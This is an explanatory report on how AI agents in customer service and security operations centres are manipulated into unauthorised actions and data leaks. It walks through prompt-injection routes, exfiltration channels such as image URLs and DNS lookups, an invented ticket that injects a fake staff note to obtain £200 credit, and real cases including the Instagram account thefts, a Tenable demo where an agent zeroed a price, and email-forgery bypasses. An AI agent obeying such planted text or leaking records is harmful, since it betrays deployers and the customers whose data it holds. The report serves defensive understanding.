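# Manipulated AI agents in customer service and cybersecurity: unauthorised commands and data leaks

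## What do these agents do, and what counts as an unauthorised command or a leak?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a task using tools, which are functions it can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a command line. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's survey of how companies use AI, similarly limits the term to systems capable of "autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow" (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Like a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can give a wrong answer, but it can also pay out money, change a password or take a server offline. Companies now run agents in customer service and cybersecurity, where much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, who can sometimes use that text to influence what the agent does.

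Attackers usually manipulate these agents through prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its deployer (the organisation that puts the agent into service and sets its permissions). The name dates from May 2022, when a Twitter user asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" could work against services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model as SQL injection works against databases, where an attacker types database commands into a form field. That same month, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison independently came up with the name "prompt injection" that September and made it widely known. Early attackers addressed the model directly, and the damage seldom went beyond embarrassment. For example, Twitter users got an automated account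 that posted about remote working to reveal its hidden instructions. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places the text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and doesn't need direct access to the model. Both forms work because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

### A refund and a laptop

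Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel never arrived. The shop's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes its next output: the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the customer's message. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request to look up the order, and ordinary software runs that request against the shop's customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of its customers and sales. The software then adds the order record to the context. The record shows that the courier lost the parcel, so the model writes a request for a £40 refund, which the software passes to the payment system. Finally, the model writes the customer a polite reply, without anyone at the shop having looked at the exchange.

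According to Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026), a survey of 3,075 customer service professionals in 13 countries, AI completes without human involvement 40% of the case-resolution interactions it takes part in. Agents also contact customers before they complain, recommend products, route incoming cases and fetch records for human staff. Of the organisations with agents, 83% run them on five or more channels, most commonly email, online chat, messaging apps, SMS and phone, and an outsider can give an agent input through any of them. Most of the agents can access at least some sensitive data, which Salesforce defines to include payment information, health records and personal identifiers, and a minority have full access to it.

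The cybersecurity agents work in or for a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) describes the job as the same everywhere: gather data, spot threats in it, sort the alerts, investigate the serious ones and respond. The data is telemetry, meaning the logs, alerts and error reports that systems produce about their own activity.

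Suppose the security software on a laptop raises an alert because a spreadsheet has launched a command-line program. The SOC's agent reads the alert and searches the logs for the internet addresses the laptop has contacted and the accounts that have signed in to it. It finds one of those addresses in two older alerts. It then calls a tool that isolates the laptop by cutting every network connection except the one the security team needs to examine it. As in the shop example, the model reads its context, requests a tool, receives the result and repeats, but here the tools are more powerful and no customer is typing messages to the agent.

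Text from outsiders still reaches these agents. Even when a login fails, the log records the username that the person chose to enter. People also write to the SOC directly. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 77% of respondents said that problems reported by users trigger a response from their team, compared with 86% for alerts from security software on individual machines and 78% for automated alerts from the central log system.

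### How many organisations use them

The two best recent figures for customer service differ by a factor of seven. A Salesforce survey in March and April 2026 found that 66% of service organisations used agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. Salesforce sells such agents, although respondents did not know it had commissioned the survey. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people across all industries in May and June, and only 9% reported scaling agents in service operations.

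Most of the gap probably arises because the surveys asked different questions. McKinsey's 9% covers only companies that are scaling agents, the stage after experimenting and piloting, so a company trying out a support agent on a tenth of its chats could truthfully report "use" to Salesforce but would not be counted by McKinsey. The denominators may also mislead, since IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* explains that McKinsey put the question only to people whose organisations regularly use AI in that function, then recalculated the answers as a share of everyone surveyed, including people at firms with no AI in customer service. Together, the surveys suggest that most service departments now have an agent somewhere and far fewer depend on one. Use seems likely to grow, as Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service and support leaders and found that their spending on AI had risen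 by 38% while their overall budgets grew by 2%.

It is harder to establish how many SOCs use AI agents. Crowley reports that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but that category includes statistical detectors with no language model in them. Only 36% of respondents have made the tools a defined part of the SOC's work. Another 43% use them outside any defined workflow, so it is unclear who, if anyone, has decided what the tools may read and do. The Hacker News (2026), in an article contributed by a commercial partner, cites a survey of roughly 200 SOCs that found the use of AI agents specifically rose 118% in a year. Without a starting level, that could mean a rise from 5% to 11% or from 30% to 65%.

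The autonomy that security operations centres (SOCs) give AI is better documented. In a survey of security professionals by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 14% said AI in their SOC can act independently, including taking some steps to contain or repair an attack. Another 70% said it can act once a person approves, and 13% said it only makes recommendations. Among executives, the share reporting high autonomy was 18%, so some of them may overestimate how freely their agents can act. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that what appears to be the same survey covered more than 1,500 people. By these figures, AI can act in about five out of six SOCs, but in most of those a person must approve the action first.

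### Whose permission is missing

An act is unauthorised when it needs someone's permission and doesn't have it. The missing permission may be the deployer's. For example, a shop that refunds lost parcels has not agreed to refund a coat the buyer has worn for a year, and a bank's security team has not agreed to let its agent isolate a healthy payment server. In a security operations centre (SOC), the permission needed is nearly always the deployer's.

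In customer service, the authorisation that matters is often the account holder's. Changing the email address on an account is part of a support agent's job, but it helps a thief if someone other than the owner asked for the change, as in the thefts of Instagram accounts through a support agent. The deployer wanted the agent to change email addresses, though not in these cases, and the agent broke no written rule.

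The data subject is the person whom a piece of information describes, and need not hold an account. For example, a wholesaler's CRM contains the names and mobile numbers of buyers at its client companies. Each client company is an account holder, and its buyers are data subjects. Permission here includes what people expect to happen with their data, not only what they have consented to in writing. Someone who orders a sofa expects the shop to give their address to the courier, but not to anyone who asks for it. A stranger who talks a support agent into reading out another customer's order history lacks permission from the shop and from that customer, who is both the account holder and the data subject.

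A "command" here means an operating-system command or any other tool call that changes something, such as issuing a refund, setting a new password or closing an alert. A leak happens whenever information reaches someone not entitled to it. It changes nothing and may need no powerful tool, since any agent that can read a record and write a reply can leak that record. Exfiltration is a leak that moves data out of the organisation, as when an agent emails salary records to an attacker. Showing those records to a curious colleague is a leak but not exfiltration.

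Ordinary access controls do not catch most of this. When the request for the £40 refund arrives, the payment system checks whether the agent is allowed to issue refunds of that size, and pays if it is. It cannot check whether the parcel really went missing. The deployer gave the agent permission to issue refunds in general, months before anyone claimed this one. An agent can therefore have technical permission for an act that nobody authorised, and the log will show a valid request from a valid program.

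Computer scientists call a program in that position a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The person in the chat window could not have called the refund function directly. A £50 cap would limit the loss, but it would not distinguish an honest £40 claim from a dishonest one. Under human approval, the arrangement most of Darktrace's respondents described, a person authorises each act separately. The value of that approval depends on whether the approver sees the underlying evidence or only the agent's account of it.

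### Four grades of evidence

Reports of manipulated agents range from criminal cases to thought experiments, and headlines tend to flatten the difference. Four grades cover them.

- A real attack: someone without the deployer's permission used the technique against a live system for gain or to do harm. An attempt that failed still counts, as a failed attack. These cases prove that criminals find the method worth their time. They are also the least complete, since victims publish little and some never notice.
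- A demonstration on a real product: researchers made a product that customers actually use misbehave, normally with their own test accounts and invented data. This proves that the product was vulnerable, in that configuration and on that date. It leaves open whether anyone else had found the flaw, and the vendor has often repaired it before the public hears.
- A laboratory test: researchers built a simulated company with made-up customers and tools, ran many attacks on the agent inside it, and counted. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Such a rate lets one compare models or defences, but it depends heavily on which attacks the researchers tried and what they allowed the agent to do.
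- A plausible scenario: someone has argued from known weaknesses that an attack would work, and nobody has yet shown it from start to finish.

The value of each kind of evidence depends on the question, so the order is not a simple ranking. A laboratory test with a thousand attempts is much better evidence than one real theft of how often an attack succeeds. But one real theft is enough to show that somebody has been hurt, which a laboratory test cannot show.

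### Incidents that look similar

Some incidents involve AI agents and stolen or exposed data without any outsider manipulating the agent.

Criminals also run their own agents. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single operator who used agents working on the operator's behalf to automate more than 100 attacks. The operator compromised 27 organisations and stole more than 600,000 card records.

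Attackers also steal an agent's access tokens, which let one program access another. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce databases of hundreds of companies. They used the tokens directly and did not need to manipulate the agent.

An agent can also leak data through its own error. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected the computer's stored variables instead and exposed live passwords. If an outsider had planted text telling the assistant to look for those passwords, the same leak would have counted as indirect prompt injection.

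## How does ordinary text make an agent act for an attacker?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Every action an agent takes, including a request to pay out money, begins as tokens the model adds in this way, so anyone who can add text to the sequence has some chance of changing what the agent does.

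### One sequence

Chat software joins the separate messages in a conversation before the model receives them. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens".

The format OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models shows how software joins messages into one sequence. Every message has one of five roles: system (basic settings), developer (the deployer's instructions and the list of tools), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (whatever a tool returns). The software writes a marker, the role's name, the message text and a closing marker, and the next message follows directly. It adds each tool result to the end of the sequence as a tool message, and the model then processes the whole sequence again from the first instruction.

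In the lost parcel case, any comment the courier's driver typed into the delivery record now sits a few hundred tokens after the shop's refund policy.

When instructions conflict, a gpt-oss model should prioritise system text, then developer, user, assistant and tool text, in that order. But the model learned this ranking from examples in training, and no separate program enforces it. All tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, the calculation by which each token's representation draws on the others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes this as a lack of any built-in distinction between instructions and data. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

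### Labels and style

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the labels' effect in laboratory experiments. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the trace left by the label itself. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output.

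Although the messages were labelled as tool output, the probe gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text in four open models, and never more than 20% of being tool text. The writing style affected how the models processed the messages more than the label did.

This matters for attacks because models learn to obey user text but only to consult tool text. Ye and colleagues planted the same command in web pages 1,000 times, varying the text around it, and counted how often an agent uploaded a secret file. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts when the probe rated the command least like user text, and in 70% when it rated the command most like user text. The four models were moderately sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the largest commercial models may separate the roles better.

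The same work suggests why a model can score almost perfectly on a standard injection test and still fail against a determined attacker. A model may ignore a planted command because it recognises the command as tool output, which would work against any wording, or because the command resembles attacks from training, which gives little protection against new ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models mostly rely on resemblance to known attacks. They also found that models identify text less strongly as system text the later it comes in the sequence, so adding more warnings to the end of a long system prompt may help little.

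Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot guarantee to. In current models the word "refund" starts out as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the shop's policy or from a stranger's complaint. Now suppose a detector examines the model's internal representation of some text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is

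½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of representations to 1 if the patterns never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector is wrong once in 100 times. It is never wrong only if there is no overlap at all.

The overlap is certain at the model's first layer, where shared words have identical representations. For the deeper layers, where context has altered each representation, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. Their result is therefore narrower than the word "impossible" suggests, and it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. The probe measurements do make the assumption plausible. Even a small error rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding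 at least once. This is why Willison (2026) calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. If a website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into an SQL command, an attacker can enter text that ends the intended command and adds another, and the database will run both. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before it handles the surname, so if an attacker types SQL into the form, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their surname.

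The US standards institute NIST (2025) sees a similar flaw in language models. Applications do not give the model data and instructions through separate channels, so attackers can put instructions where the data should be. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepted the resemblance but argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it misleads engineers into expecting an equally complete fix. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can enforce the distinction. In a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. OpenAI wrote in the same month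 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

NIST and the NCSC disagree less than it might seem, since NIST was describing what causes injections and the NCSC's David C was writing mainly about how to deal with them. NIST also says current defences do not give full protection, and that designers may want to assume injections are possible wherever a model receives untrusted text.

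A more hopeful comparison is with buffer overflows, where an attacker's data spills out of its place in memory and the computer runs it as code. Computers keep code and data in the same memory, much as a model keeps instructions and data in the same context. Pant and colleagues estimate that engineers needed roughly three decades of layered defences to contain the problem, including changes to processors and programming languages. Some researchers are now trying to change the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025), for example, proposes a design that represents instructions and data differently. The impossibility result does not cover models that truly enforce such a separation, so the NCSC's pessimism is better supported for the models companies use today than for every possible future model.

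David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into their products without designing defences against prompt injection.

### Four routes into the context, and plain persuasion

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. This definition suits a personal assistant, where the user is the person to protect, but it suits a support agent less well, because the user is often a stranger to the organisation that deploys it and may be the attacker.

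Direct injection arrives through the chat itself, whereas indirect injection can arrive by many routes. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes several: web pages that an agent retrieves, emails sent to it, images, and text that an unsuspecting user copies from a hostile page and pastes into a chat. A short planted text can also direct the model to a longer one elsewhere. The victim is often the agent's own user.

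Stored injection is indirect injection placed in a record that an agent opens later. The delay can help the attacker because the agent that opens the record may have much more access than the form or inbox that accepted it. In August 2025 Zenity Labs demonstrated this on real products, as Willison describes. An outsider's email to a helpdesk automatically became a ticket in Jira, which software teams use to track their work. When a developer asked the coding agent Cursor to look at the ticket, Cursor sometimes sent a secret access token to the researchers' website. Researchers reached Salesforce's Agentforce in a similar way, by planting text through a public web form.

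Planted text can also wait in the agent's own memory. If the agent saves the text among its long-term notes, it can return in later conversations that have nothing to do with the attacker. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Thinker to Society* that such dormant text can get past defences designed for a single exchange.

Injected text can also pass from one agent to another. In a security operations centre, for example, one agent might summarise alerts while another isolates computers. If text planted in a log survives into the summary, the second agent receives it from a trusted source, with no sign that an outsider wrote it. Greshake and colleagues foresaw injections that spread by themselves. In their example, an email agent processes a hostile message and sends copies to its user's contacts, whose agents do the same. In 2025, NIST still described this as something attackers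 "may be able to" do.

Plain persuasion is different from all of these. When a thief asks a support agent to change the email address on someone else's account, the agent correctly treats the message as a customer's request but fails to check who owns the account. Separating instructions from data would not help, because customers are supposed to make requests. An identity check also does not stop injection, because an attacker can plant text while signed in to their own account.

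OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through lies and pressure. One email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 was written like routine office correspondence and worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares an agent to a human support worker who can give refunds and will be misled by some customers.

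The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's comparison with social engineering misleading, and there is at least one good reason to be careful with it. A clerk who opens a forged memo still knows that it came by post, but in the models that Ye and colleagues examined, the label showing a text's source had little effect. The comparison is more useful for limiting damage, because a cap on refunds works equally well against a liar and an injected command.

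### The confused deputy and the broken kettle

The idea of a confused deputy comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the compiler also kept the billing file, which ordinary users could not change, and a user named that file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, found that it was, and let it overwrite the bills.

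The compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and nothing specified which to use. In an ordinary program like this, the user can fix the problem by passing an open file instead of a file name, so that the compiler writes with the user's authority. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", for which no such fix exists. The model produces each tool call from everything in its context, and the call carries no record of whose text prompted it.

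An invented example shows how this leads to a loss. A retailer's agent works through support tickets overnight. It can read tickets, issue store credit of up to £200 and email customers. An attacker with an ordinary account submits ticket 4417 through the retailer's web form.

| Step | New text in the context | Source of the text | The model's next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The returns policy, which allows credit only after staff confirm the damage; the tool descriptions; the task of handling ticket 4417 | The retailer | A request to read the ticket |
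| 2 | Two lines about a broken kettle, then a paragraph laid out as a note from the returns team, which confirms the damage and directs the agent to issue £200 | The attacker | A request to issue £200 of credit to the attacker's account |
| 3 | Confirmation of the credit | The payment system | A polite email to the customer and a request to close the ticket |

The software labels the ticket as tool output, but the false note is written like an instruction from staff. Before issuing the credit, the payment system checks that the request comes from the agent, that the agent may issue credit, that £200 is within the limit and that the customer's account exists. All four checks pass. The retailer also requires staff to confirm the damage, but only the model applies that rule, and the attacker's note appears to satisfy it.

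The retailer loses £200, or £8,000 by morning if the attacker submits a ticket from each of 40 accounts. David C recommends judging the possible harm by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Here, an attacker could cost the retailer £200 with every ticket the agent processes.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known rule for spotting dangerous agents. An agent is at risk of leaking data if it has all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out.

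The rule describes leaks well because a leak through injection needs all three conditions. The agent must receive the attacker's text, have access to private records and be able to send them out. A deployer can apply the rule by checking the agent's list of tools, without predicting an attacker's wording. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 onwards, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route for sending data out. A customer-facing support agent normally meets all three conditions from the start, since it reads customer records, receives messages from strangers and answers them.

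But checking for the trifecta would not have alerted the retailer to the kettle attack. The attacker took no private data, and the credit would have gone through even if the agent couldn't send email. An agent with no outbound connection can still reset a password, isolate a healthy server or close a genuine alert. An intruder inside a company's network may value a closed alert much more than anything the agent could send.

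NIST separates these outcomes into privacy compromises, which expose information; integrity violations, which make the system serve the attacker's purpose; and availability attacks, which stop it from working for its proper users. The trifecta covers only privacy compromises. OpenAI uses a broader test, checking for a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances). Sinks include sending data out and issuing store credit. An attacker therefore needs only a place to put text and a tool that can cause harm.

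### How data gets out

For leaks, the outbound channel matters a great deal, and many channels do not look like ways of sending data.

- Images: the agent's answer includes the web address of a picture on the attacker's server, with the stolen text added to the end of the address. The reader's browser fetches the picture automatically, and the server records the full address. An attack like this can be zero-click, meaning that the victim does not have to open a link or make any other mistake.
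- Links: the stolen text is again part of a web address, but it normally leaves only when someone clicks. Some messaging apps fetch a preview of every link, which removes even that step.
- Web requests: an agent that can browse may open the address itself, fill in a form on the attacker's site or upload a file.
- DNS lookups: before a computer contacts a website, it uses the domain name system (DNS) to turn the site's name into a numerical address. The query usually ends up at a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can have the agent look up a name that begins with the stolen text, and the text arrives even if a firewall blocks the website itself. Each name holds only about 250 characters, so a large theft takes many lookups.
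- Email: the agent can write to the attacker or forward messages. Even email to the agent's own user can leak data. In a demonstration on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that Willison reported in May 2026, the agent could email its user without approval, and images in the email sent data out when the user opened it.
- Replies: if the attacker is the customer in the chat, the agent's answer delivers the data directly. Blocking suspicious web addresses makes no difference, because the answer contains none.

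Many deployers restrict agents to a list of approved websites, but an attacker can still collect data through an approved website. The email product Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. In a demonstration that Willison described in January 2026, a planted email made Superhuman's AI submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical information, to the attacker's Google Form. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's servers, so researchers were able to make it upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.

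Claude's browsing tool could leak personal data even though it was barred from opening web addresses that Claude had made up. It could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had built a site whose links let a visitor spell out words letter by letter. Claude followed the links to spell out the user's name, home city and employer, which the site recorded. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

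## How have support agents been made to take actions nobody authorised?

In the best-documented real attack on a support agent, thieves took over thousands of Instagram accounts in spring 2026 by asking Meta's AI assistant for help. In demonstrations, some of them months earlier, researchers got other support agents to cut prices, send fraudulent messages and create administrator accounts.

### The Instagram thefts

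In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people locked out of Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it said it was extending the assistant to all accounts and would let it reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the thefts. The assistant addressed a real problem, since owners of locked accounts had spent weeks in exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). Meta credits its agents with a 30% rise in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts in 2025, according to The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026).

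The thieves needed neither the victim's password nor access to the victim's email. A video of the method circulated online, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, quotes a description of its steps:

1. The thief used a VPN, a service that disguises a computer's location, to appear to be near the account holder.
2. The thief opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to add a new email address to the victim's account.
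3. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address, which belonged to the thief.
4. The thief typed the code into the chat, and the assistant displayed a button for resetting the password.
5. The thief chose a new password and took over the account.

The code proved only that the thief could read a mailbox whose address they had just supplied, and nothing connected that mailbox to the account. Meta appears to have relied partly on location to judge ownership, which is why the VPN mattered. In some cases the system also asked for a selfie, and MacRumors (2026) reports that attackers used AI to get past that check too.

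The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta calls its Nebraska count an "upper bound" in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to that state's attorney general. It counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an intruder had probably entered. Some of the supposed intruders may have been owners recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek also treats the national total as an upper bound.

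Android Authority, summarising a New York Times report, gives a larger total of about 34,000 affected accounts, of which thieves compromised roughly 20,000. The totals are compatible if the larger one includes accounts where thieves triggered a reset but could not sign in. According to The Star, internal Meta documents also show that more than 3,500 accounts had their user names changed. Those cases are the hardest to explain as owners recovering their own accounts, because an owner has little reason to give up the name.

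Thieves wanted some accounts for their short usernames, which are collectors' items. The hackers behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars, Krebs on Security reports. Other accounts were useful for publicity. Pro-Iranian images appeared on the Obama White House account, which had posted nothing since 2017, and on the account of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Quartz (2026) also names the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the security researcher Jane Wong among the victims. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

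Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message, stopped the thieves, although early reports conflicted on this. According to a 10 June correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), hackers could trigger password resets on protected accounts but could not take them over. Meta said the same in its letter, as did the hackers who released the video, although they had reason to exaggerate. The confusion is understandable, since an owner with two-factor authentication could still discover that a stranger had reset the password.

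The start date is less certain. Engadget, citing 404 Media, notes that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. Either they began discussing it weeks before the first thefts, or the earliest thefts are missing from Meta's records.

### The repair

Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it identified the attack, and cancelled every outstanding reset link the faulty code had produced. It also required an identity check on all potentially affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. Its spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that Meta had resolved the issue.

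On 2 June more people reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels said the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Some developers claimed that Meta had removed only the button that opened the support chat and left the service behind it reachable, Android Authority reported. These reports do not establish that the thefts continued, because owners whom Meta had locked out as a precaution would also have reported losing access, and people selling stolen accounts gain from saying they can still get more. Meta wrote in its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June and sent to users, that it had fixed the bug.

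### Did the thieves trick the model?

Most reporters wrote that hackers had tricked the chatbot, but Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault was a bug in "a separate code path". That code failed to compare the email address in the request with the address on the account. Stone likewise said that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) includes both versions without resolving the difference.

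The thief's request was short and polite, much like one from a real customer. The thief lied about who was asking and where they were, but planted no text that posed as instructions from Meta, so this was persuasion and not prompt injection. Both "tricked" and "persuasion" may be too strong, because the thief asked only once and the published accounts of the video describe no resistance.

Meta's explanation holds up because the missing check is enough to explain the thefts. If Meta had replaced the model with an ordinary web form but left the check broken, a thief could still have received the reset link by entering the victim's user name and the thief's own email address. Repairing the check would have blocked the reset even if the thief had completely convinced the model, because the email addresses did not match.

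The agent may still have been at fault. Meta's lawyers wrote the letter, and an ordinary bug is less embarrassing than an unreliable AI product. Their description also differs slightly from the video. They describe a reset link sent to an unfamiliar address, but the video shows a request to add the address to the account, followed by a code and then a button. Meta has not published the tool's design, so these details matter. The reporters would be right if the model could decide whether to run the email check and the thieves' prompts led it to skip the check, but no public evidence suggests this. On present evidence, the thieves exploited a missing check behind the model and did not need to manipulate the model.

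Schneier expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but he argues that many others exist, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough to handle account recovery. His argument is persuasive for any system in which the model decides who owns an account, but less so where the model only collects the request and ordinary code decides. The section on defences covers the drawbacks of that second design.

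Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to check every email address against existing account information. Even if coded correctly, this check stops not only thieves but also owners who ask for help because they have lost their old mailbox and now use a new address. Those owners need another proof of identity, such as a selfie, which some attackers reportedly faked.

The Next Web argues that human staff would have verified the caller's identity. That may be right, but the same article lists bribing telecoms employees among the older ways of stealing user names. Automation certainly increased the scale beyond what a bribed clerk could have handled. Meta's upper bound averages about 450 accounts a day over the 45 days of the breach, and MacRumors reports that takeovers increased once the method became public.

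### A holiday for nothing

A missing restriction also explains most of the results of a demonstration in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). Tenable, a security company, built its own AI travel agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees make agents without programming. The travel business, its customers and their credit cards were invented.

Tenable's researchers attacked an agent that could create, read and edit bookings, and that Tenable had given written instructions to restrict its behaviour. The agent at first refused to list its tools, but it produced the full list when the researchers presented the request as part of its own instructions. They then had it change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Anyone who could open the chat could have started the attack.

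This attack, which Tenable calls a prompt injection, worked mainly because the agent was allowed to change more than it needed to. Tenable had given it a tool for editing bookings so that customers could change their travel dates and the number of guests, but the tool could edit every field, including the price. A similar gap exposed other people's card details. Tenable had chosen a tool that fetches one booking at a time, expecting this to prevent customers from seeing each other's bookings. When the researchers asked for three bookings by number, the agent called the tool three times and returned all three, without any check on whose bookings they were.

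Tenable therefore aims its remedies at the company deploying the agent, which should limit the agent's write access to the fields a customer may change, even if the company has to split up its data to do so. In the travel example, the agent could not then change a price, whatever message it received.

### Acting in someone else's name

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing real companies' support agents and earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the methods without naming the companies, so outsiders cannot check which flaws remain. But the payments suggest that the companies accepted the findings as genuine.

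Several methods began with the emailed transcripts that many support chats offer. An attacker can fill a chat with a fraudulent message and have the company email it. Security teams tend to regard this as a minor problem, but one chatbot also had a worse one. It let customers continue a conversation by email and identified them by the displayed sender address, which is easy to forge. De Ceukelaire wrote to it posing as the victim. The agent then sent the victim a phishing message (a fraud that imitates a trusted sender) from the company's real support address.

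The same forgery is more serious when an agent can edit profiles, read bills or transfer money, because anyone who can pass for the customer by email can ask it to do these things. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe ways around several of the checks companies use against impersonation.

| The company's check | How the attacker gets past it |
|---|---|
| The mail system confirms that a message really comes from the sender's domain | The message carries two sender addresses. The mail system checks the attacker's address, and the agent opens the account that matches the victim's |
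| The mail system confirms the sender, and the attacker cannot forge the victim's address | The attacker emails the victim while posing as the support desk, with an instruction in the subject line. The victim's out-of-office reply carries the instruction back to the agent from the victim's own mailbox |
| The agent emails a one-time code and limits the number of guesses | The attacker writes the victim's address in several equivalent ways. The guess counter treats each version as a new person, although they all lead to one account |
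| The agent looks up only the account of the person writing | The attacker's own address contains a second address in a part that mail systems ignore. The company's database uses the hidden one and returns the victim's profile |

These attacks mostly worked because ordinary software misidentified the sender, and the agent then carried out a request that the supposed sender was entitled to make. Almost none of them depended on persuading a model. The out-of-office method is unusual because every technical check correctly shows that the message came from the victim's mailbox. The checks fail to prevent the attack only because the system treats an automatic reply as a request, which nobody intended.

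In 2025, ServiceNow had a flaw of this kind that could have done much more harm. Many large organisations use its software to run internal helpdesks, where employees report faults and order equipment. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that someone without an account could impersonate any employee whose email address they knew.

Two mistakes together made unauthorised actions possible in ServiceNow's software. Customers can connect outside chat services to the software, and some of these connections identify themselves with a secret password. ServiceNow shipped the same secret password to every customer. Once a connection presented it, the software matched the person writing to an employee by email address alone, and required neither the employee's password nor a second factor.

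Costello demonstrated the consequences by posing as an administrator and sending a request to an example agent that ServiceNow supplied to all its customers. The agent, which could create records in any table of the database, created a new user and gave it administrator rights. Costello then reset the new user's password through the normal procedure and signed in.

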